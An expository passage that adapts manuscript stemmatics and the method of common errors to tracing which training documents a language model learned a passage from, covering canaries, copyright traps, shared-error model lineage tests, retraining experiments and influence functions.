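Suppose the scribe of N copied M but also had K on the desk. The scribe notices that Oda appears without introduction, restores the missing clause from K, and corrects "people" to "pepper". N's only remaining mistake is the broken ending, which no other manuscript shares, so an editor would draw N as an independent third branch. Wherever N's scribe had followed K, the editor would then count K and N as a majority against L and M, although N took those readings directly from K. Chiesa points out that a mixed copy like this can look like the best of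 all the manuscripts because it has so few errors.

Maas thought contamination had no remedy, writing *Gegen die Kontamination ist kein Kraut gewachsen* ("no herb grows that cures contamination"). Pasquali regarded it as a normal part of a text's history, and later scholars found partial remedies.

The easier case is a scribe who switched exemplars partway through, because the editor can split the copy at that point and treat the two parts as separate manuscripts. Trovato reports that more than 15 percent of the manuscripts of the *Commedia* show such a change. Such changes are also a reason to look for errors throughout the text, since two strong errors near the beginning are weak evidence for the relationships near the end.

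If a scribe mixed readings throughout, the editor can compare how often the copy agrees with each family. The French scholar Jacques Froger proposed in 1968 that a copy with fifteen agreements with one family and one with another should be grouped with the first, and he put the probability of this at 15/16, or 94 percent. That figure is the share of agreements, which is evidence of descent only if the scribe took most of the text from one exemplar. A scribe who corrected heavily could reverse the count.

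Neither remedy helps when the second source is lost. Timpanaro described copies that clearly belong to a faulty family but have some correct readings that no medieval scribe could have guessed. Their scribes must have consulted a manuscript from a branch that has otherwise disappeared. Editors of the Greek New Testament, whose manuscripts are thoroughly mixed, now draw a small tree of the readings at each place where the manuscripts differ, then combine the trees to judge which manuscripts could be sources of others, though they still miss some mixture.

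### Why editors prefer the harder reading

When K and α disagree and both readings make sense, the tree can't show which reading is original, so editors ask which one a scribe would more easily have changed into the other. Scribes often replace a rare word with a familiar one, on purpose or by misreading, and seldom do the opposite. Suppose one scribe in 20 would replace a certain rare word with a common one, and one in 2,000 would do the reverse. If the author was equally likely to write either word, the rare one is 100 times as likely to be the original. Editors therefore prefer the less familiar reading, which they call the harder reading.

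Sometimes nearly every manuscript has a different word at the same place. The Italian philologist Gianfranco Contini argued that this usually means the original had a difficult word, which each scribe dealt with differently. Even if no manuscript preserves that word, the editor has good reason to conjecture a difficult one.

The rule of preferring the harder reading fails when that reading is a copying error. "A pound of people" is harder than "a pound of pepper", but no editor would print it. The harder reading must also make sense and suit the author. Judging this is a question of style, which Maas considered far less settled than textual criticism. A scribe with literary ambitions may also replace a plain word with a fancy one. Sometimes the author made the change. Ariosto published *Orlando Furioso* in 1516, 1521 and 1532, and where two of these versions differ, neither reading need be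 a corruption of the other.

### Bédier's objection

Joseph Bédier published the best-known attack on the method in 1928. Of the 110 stemmas of French texts he had examined, 105 had exactly two main branches. According to the University of Helsinki's *Bédier, Joseph*, he thought this could not reflect reality and that editors wanted the freedom to choose between readings. When a tree has three branches, the majority reading settles most disagreements, but when it has two, the editor has to choose. Bédier preferred to pick one good manuscript and print it with few changes, although he often rewrote the text in his own editions.

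The main reply is that a stemma contains only the manuscripts that left surviving descendants. Suppose scribes made three copies of the original, and each copy has a 30 percent chance of having any descendants today. All three lines survive 2.7 percent of the time and exactly two survive 18.9 percent of the time, so 88 percent of the trees that still branch at the original would have two branches. If each copy's chance is only 10 percent, 96 percent would have two branches, which is close to Bédier's 105 out of 110.

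Trovato and a colleague tested the effect of lost copies on the known family tree of sixteenth-century printed editions of Sannazaro's *Arcadia*, which had three branches. Deleting 10 to 30 percent of the editions changed little, but when they deleted 70 percent or more, the tree had at least a 60 percent chance of ending up with two branches. Losses on that scale are plausible, since Trovato found that between 73 and 100 percent of the copies of early printed books with known print runs had disappeared. Critics object that printed books spread differently from manuscripts. Heavy losses could produce Bédier's pattern without any bias among editors, but this does not prove that editors were unbiased. An editor with a two-branched tree still has to choose between the branches where their readings differ.

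Bédier also objected that the reasoning is circular, since editors must decide which readings are errors before they have reconstructed the text that would settle the question. Defenders answer that some errors are obvious without that text, such as the missing clause before Oda appears. But obvious errors are few, often too few to work out the upper part of the tree.

### Building trees by computer

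Computers can compare every variant in every copy, so philologists may be able to rely less on a few chosen errors. Moors and McCollum (2025), in *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree*, tried this on the *Martijn Trilogy*, a Middle Dutch poem of 1,820 lines by Jacob van Maerlant. Eighteen copies survive, many of them fragments. Eight of the copies were found after the editors Verdam and Leendertz drew a stemma in 1918.

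Moors and McCollum first used a program that imitates the common-error method. They gave it 116 places in the text that the 1918 editors had considered important. For the copies known in 1918, it produced a tree only after they lowered its threshold for conflicting evidence, and the tree had two main branches instead of the editors' three. When they added the new copies, the program could not resolve the conflicts. Expanding the data to 435 places only added contradictions.

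They then used software from evolutionary biology, where researchers infer a tree of species from differences in DNA. The software works with Bayes' rule:

P(tree | readings) ∝ P(readings | tree) × P(tree)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the surviving copies' readings if the tree were correct, given a model of how texts change. The second is how plausible the tree was before considering those readings, which here depended on the manuscripts' dates and on estimates of how often people copied and lost them. Tresoldi (2022) stresses in *Illustrating Bayesian inference for stemmatology* that such tools collect thousands of trees instead of relying on a single best one. A grouping that appears in nearly all of them is well supported.

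Moors and McCollum analyzed the smaller and the larger set of places, each with and without the 1918 editors' opinions about which readings were original. Each of the four analyses sampled 100 million trees and kept 50,000. In all four, the earliest split generally separated two manuscripts, sometimes with a third, from the rest. The 1918 editors had placed those two closest to the common ancestor. The analyses also consistently paired two manuscripts that, according to separate research, the same scribe copied in the monastery of Herne.

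The match with the 1918 stemma held even without the editors' opinions, and Moors and McCollum call it strong but do not quantify it. It shows that the statistical results mostly agree with the experts' judgments, but not that either is right, because nobody knows the true tree. To test accuracy, researchers need artificial traditions, in which people copy a text for the experiment and the organizers record who copied from whom. When Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä compared about twenty programs on three such traditions in 2009, every program did worst on the one with the most contamination.

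Biological models only partly fit manuscripts. Animal populations mutate continually, but a manuscript's text changes only when someone copies it. Moors and McCollum allowed for this by linking the rate of change to how often people copied the poem in each period. They could not avoid the software's assumption that each copy has one parent. Their analyses placed one late, nearly complete manuscript in different parts of the tree, probably because its scribe had used several sources.

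The software also splits every ancestor into exactly two lines, although scribes may have copied a popular exemplar many times. It puts every surviving copy at the tip of a branch, so it could not place N below M. According to *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013), most tree-building methods share this limitation, although one surviving manuscript may well be the ancestor of another. These assumptions may explain why the software estimated that an average scribe changed between 25 and 70 percent of the variable places in a single copying, which Moors and McCollum themselves find hard to believe.

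Biologists also cannot usually tell which of two gene variants is older just by comparing them, whereas anyone can see that "people" came from "pepper" and not the other way around. Biologists instead infer the direction of change from dates or from a distant relative. In two of their analyses, Moors and McCollum brought back the philologist's judgment by assigning odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the readings that the 1918 editors had printed.

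## Reading a model's errors as evidence of its source

An investigator can adapt the philologists' method of common errors to a language model. If some copies of a passage have a wrong word and others do not, the word the model writes is evidence of which copies it learned from. No published study appears to have traced a passage to its source document this way, so the adapted method is still untested on real models.

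### Weighing a single word

The investigator compares all the copies that the corpus search found, word by word, and lists the places where they differ, which philologists call collation. Places where every copy agrees don't help identify the source, because the model would write the same words whichever copy it had learned. In the invented case, the list has one entry, token 72, where Article A and the forum posts in Group C differ.

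The investigator then gives the model the text up to token 71, notes which word it writes, and works out how likely that word would be under each explanation. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

ratio = P(word | the model learned Article A) / P(word | the model learned only Groups B and C)

For the invented case, made-up probabilities might look like this:

| Word at token 72 | Model learned A | Model learned only B and C | Ratio |
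|---|---|---|---|
| A's word | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
| the forum's word | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| some other word | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The model wrote A's word, which is 45 times as likely if it learned the article as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies this ratio by the odds before the test that the model learned the article. Suppose those odds were 1 to 9 because deduplication had probably removed Article A. The odds after the test are then 45 to 9, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83 percent.

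The 0.02 is the weakest figure. If a model trained only on the forum's version would write A's word 10 percent of the time, the ratio drops to 9 and the odds after the test are even. An investigator could estimate this probability by taking other passages that the corpus contains only as misquotations and counting how often the model still writes the right word.

Further variants add evidence quickly. Suppose the posts also have "Thursday" at token 85 where the article has "Tuesday", and the model writes "Tuesday". If the probability of that is 0.8 when the model learned from the article and 0.04 when it learned from the posts, the ratio is 20. Multiplying this by the earlier ratio of 45 gives 900, which changes odds of 1 to 9 into 100 to 1.

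Multiplying the evidence from the two readings is correct only if they are independent under each explanation. They would not be if a model learned both correct words from a corrected version of the forum quotation, posted somewhere the search did not reach, without seeing the full article. Repeating the prompt a hundred times measures the model's probability for a word more precisely, but the samples are not independent evidence about its source because they all come from the same model.

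### Why a predictable word is worth little

Suppose the disagreement is a typing error. The article has "at dawn" and the posts have "a dawn". A model that learned only the posts might still write "at" 60 percent of the time, because the phrase is almost always correct elsewhere in its training data. The ratio for "at" is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and it would take ten independent corrections of this kind to outweigh the one word at token 72.

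The typing error would be much better evidence. A model that learned only the article might write "a dawn" once in a thousand attempts, while a model that learned the posts might write it 400 times in a thousand, a ratio of 400 in favor of the posts. A correct reading is strong evidence only where a model, like a scribe, could not easily have corrected the competing error.

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used hard-to-guess words to separate memorization from guessing in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*. They hid one such word of a passage at a time and asked a chat model to fill the gap. They chose words that BERT, a much smaller model, gave a low probability or ranked below many alternatives, such as "hexagon" in "you're basically a hexagon". They counted a passage as memorized if the chat model restored at least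 two of these words, because it could restore one by luck.

One study tested GPT-4 on excerpts, with some words hidden, from popular novels and from books published after the model's training data ended. When the hidden words were characters' names, 82 percent of the flagged passages came from the popular novels. Because the two groups were about equal in size, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 for a flagged passage. With the usual completion test, the share was 57 percent, a ratio of 1.3.

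The most precise version of the word test flagged only 14 percent of the hundred articles from the New York Times exhibit. Its ratio was about 2.3, with a hundred newer CNN articles as controls.

Even the ratio of 4.6 probably overstates how well the method works, since a model can learn the names in a famous novel from plot summaries. The test also doesn't identify the source, because a rare word that every copy shares is evidence only that the model learned the text somewhere. A word can show where only if it is hard to guess and differs between copies.

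### An old line in *Harry Potter*

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, can produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a six-token prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's output with the copy in Books3, a collection of pirated books in the model's training data. The word-level similarity was 99.2 percent. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, like those between printed editions, since the Books3 copy is British and has "Mummy" where the model wrote "Mommy".

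The researchers found that one of the model's apparent inventions in the first chapter was the original wording, which editions printed before 2004 contain. In the Books3 copy, the giant Hagrid says he had best get the motorbike away. The model had him say "I'll be takin' Sirius his bike back" in every configuration the researchers used to search for the likeliest text.

According to The Lexicon's *Edits and Changes to the Text of PS*, a page on a fan site, the publishers changed the line because it did not fit Sirius's character as it developed in later books. British and Canadian editions adopted the change, but American editions had not by the summer of 2005.

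The old line is strong evidence of another source, because a model that had learned only the Books3 text would be unlikely to produce it by chance. *Harry Potter and the Transfiguration of Language*, a page-by-page comparison of the British and American editions, begins with "neighbours" and "neighbors", and there are many such pairs. Together these spellings count as only one piece of evidence, because a model that writes American English will use American spellings throughout, whatever it learned the story from. Still, both the spelling and the old line fit an early American edition.

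So the Books3 copy, which Meta had trained the model on, was not the only source of the chapter. The line does not prove that the model learned from a complete early edition, because fans have discussed the change for years and The Lexicon's page prints the old wording beside the new.

Another of the paper's results shows that a difference can be hard to classify. Given the first sentence of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", the same model produced roughly the first 68 percent of the essay almost word for word. It wrote "21" where the Books3 copy has "twenty-one" and left out the section headings. Cooper and colleagues treat these as formatting differences. But the essay appeared in *The Atlantic* before Coates put it in a book, so the numerals could also come from the magazine's version. An investigator would have to add the magazine text to the collation to check, and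 even a match would be modest evidence, since a model might choose numerals anyway.

### A nonsense phrase with two origins

"Vegetative electron microscopy" looks like an ideal indicative error. The meaningless phrase had appeared in 22 scientific papers by April 2025. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* recounts that a Russian chemist who searches for fraudulent papers noticed it in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who does similar work, suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" in the left column is directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that read straight across the page would join them.

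Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced this error to the scanning of two papers from the 1950s. They then tested whether language models had learned it by giving each model snippets of the original papers and checking whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely completions of a prompt by one version of GPT-3.5 all contained it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. From what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

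The phrase has a second possible origin. It also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Two unrelated errors produced the same nonsensical phrase, a case of polygenesis. Both sources predate GPT-3's training, so the phrase alone is little evidence for one over the other.

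The text around the phrase would be more informative. If a model continues the phrase with the words that follow in the right-hand column of the 1959 article, the faulty scan is the more likely source. If it continues with a description of sample preparation, the papers are more likely.

The comparison between models is suggestive, but GPT-2 is much smaller than GPT-3 and might have failed to learn a rare phrase that was in its data. Later models are weaker evidence about the original source than GPT-3 is, because by then researchers had begun to publish more papers containing the phrase, some of which may include text written by a model.

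### Shared mistakes between models

The common-error argument has worked well for deciding whether one model came from another. In 2024, Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, and social media users noticed that its code closely resembled that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that ModelBest then found that both models could read the ancient characters on a set of bamboo strips from China's Warring States period, and that both made the same mistakes. ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labeling the characters by hand and had not published the data. Another group could hardly have made the same errors independently. Caixin Global's *Stanford students apologize after being accused of copying Chinese AI model* (2024) reports that two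 of the students apologized for not doing full due diligence.

*Stemma* turns this kind of argument into a procedure explicitly modeled on the philologists' method. Multiple-choice questions stand in for lines of text, models for manuscripts, and the models' answers for readings. The procedure discards every question that the source model answers correctly. It keeps the wrong answers that the source still gives when the options are reordered, that have a clear lead over the alternatives, and that an unrelated model seldom gives. It then asks the suspect model the 40 best questions.

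The paper measured how much each step helps, using 770 pairs of public models. Its score is the AUC, here the chance that a related pair of models agrees more than an unrelated pair:

| Questions used | AUC |
|---|---|
| 40 at random | 0.751 |
| 40 that the source answers wrongly | 0.844 |
| the same, after filtering for stable and unusual answers | 0.948 |
| the 40 best of these | 0.967 |

Dropping the correct answers helped, and filtering out common or inconsistent mistakes helped even more. In one example, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer as its source, the base version, on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On the selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. These results support the principle that rare shared errors reveal descent. They do not test whether such errors can identify the document behind a passage, because a chat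 version inherits nearly everything from one base model, while a passage may have hundreds of sources.

Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, using language technology to study how texts change as they are copied. *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated* (2022) uses machine translation to place manuscripts in a family tree. Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025), in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, had six models take the place of scribes by paraphrasing invented news reports, then tested how well the copies together indicate the original.

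### Marks planted on purpose

An author can also plant errors deliberately instead of waiting for accidental ones. Mapmakers have added towns and streets that do not exist, and dictionary editors have added invented names, so that a rival who copied the work would copy the fiction too. The counterpart in machine learning is called a canary. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used an early example, the phrase "my credit card number is" followed by made-up digits, to measure what a small model had memorized.

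Benchmark developers also use canaries to help keep test questions out of training data. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions, contain a unique hexadecimal string, with a request that model developers exclude any page containing it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that several models have reproduced the string, among them GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models could not have guessed it, but other benchmarks have copied the string into their own files, and bloggers have quoted it when writing about AI tests. A model that reproduces the string must therefore have trained on some page containing it, but not necessarily one with BIG-bench questions.

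For ordinary publications, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried invented sentences that they called copyright traps. They had Llama 2 7B write the traps, inserted one trap repeatedly at random points in each of several thousand public-domain books, and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a new model with 1.3 billion parameters that trained on 3 trillion tokens. They then compared the model's predictions for these traps with its predictions for similar sentences that they had left out. For books without traps, two existing detection methods did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The best of three attacks on the traps gave these AUCs:

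| Times planted | 25 tokens long | 50 tokens long | 100 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with very many repetitions had much effect. Among those, traps with more surprising wording worked better. Their AUC was about 0.8, against 0.65 for the most predictable ones. Even with an AUC of 0.748, a single trap is poor evidence, since a sentence the model never saw would outscore it about one time in four. A publisher with many pages could combine several traps. Ten would give an AUC of about 0.98 if the traps are independent and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

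Deduplication is the main threat to traps. Developers who delete repeated runs of 50 tokens would leave at most one copy of a 100-token trap, and the table shows that one copy is almost useless. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried to avoid this by changing four tokens in every copy. In a smaller test with ten copies, the changes reduced the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. When the changes were evenly spaced, the longest run shared by any two copies averaged 41 tokens, short enough to escape the filter. A developer who knows about traps could still look for them.

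Unlike an accidental error, a trap can also be hidden from readers. Meeus and colleagues put one in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the crawling software behind Common Crawl collected it. A reader who copies a paragraph from the screen into a forum would normally leave the trap behind. If Article A had contained a trap, Group C would not contain it, and signs of the trap in the model would point to the article's page or to a site that had copied the page automatically. The publisher has to plant the trap before the developer collects the data, so traps can't help with models that already exist.

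### Where the comparison with manuscripts breaks down

A model learns from all the copies of a text in its corpus, so it normally mixes readings from several sources, which philologists call contamination. It therefore has no single place in a family tree of copies, and its source may change from one word to the next. The closest philological parallel is the Greek New Testament, for which scholars draw a separate tree of readings at each place where the manuscripts disagree.

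Mixture can also hide the influence of a single source when most of the other sources use a different wording. The probabilities in the first table assumed that a model that had learned Article A would usually write its word. Suppose instead that the model trained on both the article and the sixty posts, and wrote the forum's word with probability 0.88 and A's word with probability 0.10 because the posts' wording dominated. Seeing the forum's word then gives a ratio of 0.88 / 0.95 = 0.93, which is almost no evidence against the article. A's word would still give a ratio of 5 in its favor. This happened with the bike line in *Harry Potter*, where the Books3 copy was in the training data but the model favored a different reading.

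Changing where the prompt starts may help detect such a hidden witness. If the prompt runs from token 1 to token 71, only Article A contains all of it. If it starts at token 50, every forum post does too. A model that writes A's word after the long prompt and the forum's word after the short one has probably learned both versions.

Sampling also introduces differences that appear in no copy of the text. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 at each of twenty disputed places, a sampled output will get about two of them wrong on average. Such slips accumulate in long outputs, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) looks for near-verbatim blocks, because exact equality is too strict a test for passages of thousands of tokens. A slip that comes from sampling should vary between runs. A reading that returns every time, like the bike line, comes from what the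 model learned. Some slips follow a pattern, though. Llama 3.1 70B occasionally skipped single-line paragraphs, so a missing one would be weak evidence of a faulty source, just as eye-skip is among scribes.

The two sentences that GPT-4 skipped in the New York Times article on taxi loans may be a case of this kind. If a reprint on another site also lacks them, GPT-4 probably learned the article from that reprint, which would support OpenAI's account of where the text came from. If every copy includes them, the omission is GPT-4's own error.

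Finally, the absence of an error proves little. A model may have learned a faulty copy and still write the correct word, because better copies outnumbered the faulty one or the correction is easy to guess. Later training could plausibly remove some copying errors too. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), base models can repeat false statements from their data, and training after that stage reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

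Developers can also suppress memorized text altogether. Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 the models they tested no longer reproduced the articles in the Times exhibit exactly, and they attribute this to further training or output filters. If a developer has released the base model, an investigator should look for the errors there.

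## Testing which documents were needed: retraining and attribution

In the invented case, the model's word at token 72 raised the odds from 1:9 to 5:1 that it had learned Article A, but this is still an inference from the output. To find out whether the model needed the article, an investigator can remove it from the corpus, retrain, and check whether the new model still produces the passage.

### Models that saw a document and models that did not

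The most careful version of this test measures counterfactual memorization, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) defined in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. It is the difference between how well models predict a document after training on it and how well they predict it otherwise:

mem(x) = E[M(f_S, x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(f_S, x) | x ∉ S]

Here x is the document, S is a random part of the corpus, f_S is a model trained on S, and M scores how well that model predicts x. E is the average over many choices of S and many training runs. Zhang and colleagues defined M as the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is correct, given the true text before each one. If models trained on a document guess 80 percent of its tokens correctly and other models guess 45 percent correctly, its counterfactual memorization is 0.35.

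The averages are necessary because training is partly random. Two models trained on the same corpus can differ because they start from different parameters and are trained on the documents in a different order. Removing one document among millions usually changes a model less than this randomness does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) demonstrated the problem with a small neural network. After a single example was removed, the network's outputs varied so much between runs that the predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated. The effects became visible only in averages over a very large number of runs.

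Training a new set of models for every document would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues reused one set for all of them. They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents. About 100 of the models had seen any given document, and 300 had not. A document's score measures how much better the first group predicted it than the second. Among news articles, the highest scores went to unusual texts, such as an announcement entirely in capitals. A report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, while an automated report on new stock options scored 0.04 because many other pages followed the same template.

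Researchers can use the same models to trace a text to its source. They measure M on a second text, x′, while still comparing models trained on x with models trained without it, which gives the counterfactual influence of x on x′. In the pairs with the highest influence, the two texts were almost identical. Training on a Reuters report about archaeologists in a dusty cave raised accuracy on a second copy of that report by 0.38. An Associated Press story about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another site's version by 0.12, and one site's report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on a different site's report by 0.04. When researchers measure influence by retraining, the documents that contain the text rank highest.

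### Four versions of the training data

With two possible sources, an investigator needs four versions of the corpus: one with both Article A and the fragments (Groups B and C), one with only the fragments, one with only the article, and one with neither. No published study appears to have applied this two-by-two design in full to a passage that a language model reproduced.

The following figures are made up for illustration. As before, the model gets tokens 1 to 50 and should produce tokens 51 to 100. The middle columns give probabilities, and the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the two before it.

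| Training data | The other 49 tokens | A's word at token 72 | Whole continuation | Tokens guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A and fragments | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.585 | 50 of 50 |
| Fragments only | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 49 of 50 |
| Article A only | 0.0011 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 46 of 50 |
| Neither | almost 0 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 28 of 50 |

Removing Article A lowers the probability of the whole continuation from 0.585 to 0.012, a loss of 98 percent. Removing the fragments lowers it to 0.001, a loss of more than 99 percent. The two losses add up to nearly 200 percent, so they cannot be each source's share of the credit. The model needed both sources to give the continuation a high probability.

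The other columns show that the fragments supplied most of the text and the article supplied the distinctive word. Without the article, the other 49 tokens are almost as probable as before (0.60 against 0.65), but without the fragments the model is very unlikely to produce them all together. At token 72, removing the fragments makes no difference, but without the article the probability of A's word falls almost to zero.

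The answer therefore depends on what the investigator scores. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of tokens the model guesses correctly. Leaving out the article lowers that share by 1 token in 50, so the article's counterfactual memorization is only 0.02. Yet greedy decoding would produce the passage word for word if the model had trained on the article, and would go wrong at token 72 if it had not. Token 72 is the right thing to score if the dispute is whether the developer had the full article, but the other 49 tokens matter more if the dispute is how the model came to produce a long stretch of the newspaper's prose.

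Removing one source at a time is not enough either. Suppose the forum posts had quoted the article correctly, and the web had held enough full copies for the model to learn the article from those alone. The model could then have learned it from either source, so removing just one would change nothing, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To see their effect, the investigator would also need to train a version of the model with neither source.

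A real experiment would need several training runs for each version, because Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models retrained on the same corpus complete partly different sets of sequences. Suppose an investigator trains five models with Article A and five without it, and greedy decoding produces the passage in all of the first five and none of the others. If the article made no difference, five successes among ten runs would all fall in the group trained with it only 1 time in 252. Testing four versions with five runs each would take twenty training runs for one passage.

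The order of the training data also matters for a page that occurs once. *Train Once, Answer All* confirmed that a batch of text becomes much more probable immediately after the model trains on it, and that the model then loses much of this gain. The same article could therefore have a large effect near the end of training and very little near the beginning. The investigator should either keep the original order or average the results over runs with different orders.

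The way the investigator removes text can also bias the result. Deleting Article A before deduplication might make the filter keep a Group B page that it would otherwise have dropped, so the deletion should come afterwards. An incomplete deletion leaves full copies in the version that is supposed to contain only fragments, and the investigator then credits the fragments with text the model learned from a full copy. Deleting too much makes the model worse at everything. As a check, the investigator can instead delete the same number of unrelated news pages and retrain, which should leave the passage's probability about the same.

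Removing a source can make the correct text more likely. In an experiment described below, removing sentences about Warsaw from the training data made models better at naming Prague as the Czech capital, apparently because Warsaw no longer competed as an answer. Removing the sixty forum posts might likewise make the correct token 72 more likely, since they all contain a competing word.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the published experiment closest to this design. They trained small GPT-2 models on 1,000 documents mixed with exact copies and near-duplicates of a target sequence, ranging from 180 near-duplicates and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no near-duplicates. They compared each model with one trained on the same mixture without the exact copies. Counterfactual memorization rose as exact copies replaced near-duplicates. But the numbers of exact copies and near-duplicates changed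 together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The near-duplicates also shared only 20 percent of their tokens with the target and were otherwise gibberish, which makes them a poor stand-in for a forum quotation.

Testing many passages at once would reduce the number of training runs needed per passage. *Train Once, Answer All* combined ten experiments, and a test on saved checkpoints found that they hardly affected one another. An investigator with a thousand disputed passages could put a quarter of them in each of the four conditions, train a model, then rotate the conditions and train again. Four runs would cover every passage in every condition, and five repetitions would still take twenty runs in total. This would work only if the passages did not share sources.

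### Why removing one copy changes almost nothing

Testing copies one at a time makes a much-copied text look as if it had no source. If the investigator deletes a single forum post, the probability of the 49 tokens might fall only from 0.600 to 0.599, because 59 other posts contain the same words. Deleting each post in turn would give sixty effects of 0.001, which add up to 0.06, a tenth of what the posts and aggregator pages contribute together.

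Zhang and colleagues' random subsets have the same limitation. Each document was in a quarter of the subsets, so the chance that a model trained on none of the sixty posts is 0.75⁶⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. In practice, every model trained without a given post has still trained on others like it. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for rare information, not common text. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the memorization score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates.

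A model may still be able to produce a text that has a low score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with its true answer and with four copies of that answer, each with one token replaced by a random one. The researchers measured self-influence, which is how much training on a record reduces the model's prediction error on that record, and how closely greedy decoding reproduced the true answer.

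| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of output to the true answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, but the models reproduced them five times as well. The last row is the most useful for tracing a passage. The text has a single source when one record's influence is nine times that of any other, but several sources could substitute for one another when the top two are nearly equal. For one record that Meeus and colleagues examined, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four altered copies.

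Comparing two models takes less compute but doesn't solve the problem of copies. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a pair of models trained on complementary halves of a dataset gives the right counterfactual effect on average, although the estimate from any single pair is noisy. About thirty of the sixty posts would land in each half, so both models would train on the quotation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a model with a reference model that had had less exposure to the code in question. The reference model still wrote up to 4.3 percent of the functions almost verbatim, in the case of the programming language Rust. Only 0.3 to 1.0 percent of functions, depending on the dataset, came out almost verbatim from the first model but not from the reference model. The comparison cannot show whether the reference model wrote functions almost verbatim because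 it had seen copies elsewhere or because there are few natural ways to write them.

The remedy is to search the corpus for the passage and its pieces, sort the pages by what they contain, and delete each group as a whole. In the invented case, the posts with the wrong word form one group and the aggregator pages another. Testing Article A, Group B and Group C separately would take eight versions of the corpus instead of four.

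### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large commercial model twenty times to settle one passage is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a document's effect from the finished model. For any text, software can compute a gradient, a list of how much the model's error on that text changes with each parameter. If a forum post and the disputed passage have similar gradients, a training step that improved the model on the post also improved it on the passage. If the gradients are unrelated, the post had little effect on the passage.

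An influence function measures this overlap, with a correction for the rest of the corpus. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it from statistics to neural networks in 2017. For a document d and a passage q, the usual formula is

I(d, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

where g_d and g_q are the two gradients and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over the whole training set curves as the parameters change. A high positive score predicts that the passage would become less probable without the document.

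A model with two parameters shows what H does. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the passage, (2, 0) for one page and (0, 4) for another. Multiplying matching numbers and adding gives the first page a score of 3 × 2 = 6 and the second 1 × 4 = 4, so the first looks more influential. Now suppose nearly every document in the corpus depends on the first parameter, perhaps because it controls general news style, and H is 10 for that parameter and 1 for the other. One page can then hardly change the first parameter, because the rest of the corpus constrains it. Dividing by H lowers the first page's score to 0.6 and leaves the second's at 4, which reverses the ranking.

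The formula estimates the effect of giving one document slightly less weight in training. It assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the error, but large models usually stop training before that. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues explain that the standard corrections for this problem make the formula estimate something other than the effect of leaving the document out.

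H is also far too large to compute. A model with a billion parameters would need a table of a billion times a billion numbers, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler:

| Method | What it does about H |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (GradSim, Grad-Dot) | Leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly |
| TracIn | Leaves it out, but adds up comparisons from several versions of the model saved during training |
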